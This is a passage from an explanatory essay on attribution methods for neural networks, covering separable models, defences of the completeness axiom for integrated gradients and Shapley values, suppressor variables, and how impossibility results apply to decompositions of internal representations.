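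Liu and Hiabu propose replacing additivity with separability. A function is separable if it is a product of functions that each take one input, h₁(x₁) × h₂(x₂) × … . The ½ example and the left half's brightness in the toy generator are both the product x₁x₂. A separable account describes each with one product, without the interaction term that an additive account needs.

Liu and Hiabu illustrate the advantage of requiring positive factors with partial dependence, which plots the average output against one input while the others vary as they do in the data. For x₁x₂, the plot for x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂. If that average is zero, the plot is flat even though x₁ affects the output. For any separable function, the plot for input j is h_j times a constant, the average product of the other factors. Because Liu and Hiabu require every factor to be positive, this constant can't be zero and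 the plot always shows the factor's true shape. Positive factors also have a consistent meaning, because a larger factor always makes the product larger, whereas with mixed signs one factor could reverse the effect of another.

Few functions are a single product, so Tensor Separation Learning fits a sum of stages. Each stage is one positive product minus another, fitted to the error left by the previous stages. In the paper's tests, the resulting models were competitive with black-box models on regression benchmarks.

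The stages bring back some of the problems that separability was meant to avoid. Two products can cancel, just as interactions can, and a reader has to combine several products to get a prediction. The function x₁ + x₂, which two additive scores describe perfectly, needs two products. The method also trains a new model from data, so it doesn't explain an existing network. Finally, nothing in a product such as 4 × 2 = 8 determines how much of the 8 is due to the 4.

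### What defenders of the axioms reply

The most common defence of completeness is that it gives the scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of an attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) similarly argues that completeness allows each score to be read as a portion of the output's change. Without such a condition, someone could double all the scores without making them wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues add that completeness is especially desirable when the output's numerical value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. The impossibility theorems do not refute this defence, because it concerns the size of a past difference, not what would happen next.

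Another defence is that experiments are a poor substitute for axioms. If blanking out the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the attribution may be wrong, the model may behave badly, or the blanked picture may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that separated these explanations. The argument is weaker when a user has a specific question about the model, since running the model on the relevant inputs answers it without grading an attribution.

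*HarsanyiNet* describes the Shapley value as relatively faithful because it is the only division that satisfies the axioms. But the axioms don't specify v(S), and they lead to each interaction being shared equally among its inputs, even when this hides how the inputs work together. The paper's architecture partly avoids the second problem because a researcher can inspect the interactions before dividing them among the inputs. Each hidden unit represents one interaction and becomes zero if any input involved is masked, and the output is a weighted sum of these units.

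Some criticisms of complete methods depend on which question the scores are meant to answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that Shapley values and integrated gradients give weight to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, one sensor might record a signal plus noise while a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a nonzero score although its reading contains no information about the signal. That score correctly describes the model, which does use the second sensor, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which measurements are related to the target.

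### Which results apply to components of a representation

Equal sharing loses the same information for vectors as for scores. In the earlier two-patch example, the OR components were (2, 0, 0) for the first patch, (0, 0, 3) for the second and (0, 1, 0) for the pair. Giving each patch half of the shared component produces (2, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 3). These add up to the full vector, (2, 1, 3), but the correct vector for the first patch alone is (2, 1, 0). Sharing the AND components produces the same two vectors, so it also erases the difference between the trigger rules. The decomposition of image generators by Chen, Cheng and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping a separate component for every set of patches.

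For the same reason, the lower bound from *Sum-of-Parts* doesn't apply to a decomposition with a component for every set, but it does apply when a researcher gives each feature in a learned dictionary a single score for its effect on the output. If later layers multiply two features, the scores will be wrong for some combinations of features, even if the dictionary reconstructs the representation perfectly.

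The impossibility theorems transfer most directly to methods that divide an output among components. The downstream map g is then the model, and the components' strengths are its inputs. The x in the table of one-input models could be a component's strength, from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the actual representation. If g is flexible enough, a component's share of the output change doesn't determine whether slightly strengthening that component would raise or lower the output. This limitation applies to extensions of integrated gradients to internal neurons, such as the one in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, and to contributions like those that CODEC calculates.

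The theorems don't apply to the sum of the component vectors, which describes only f, not g. A researcher who splits f by coordinate gets the same components whatever the rest of the network does. The components for image generators contain more information about g, because each entry in their table comes from a search that runs the generator. But the table includes each component only at full strength or not at all, so two generators could have identical tables and still respond in opposite ways when someone weakens a component by a tenth.
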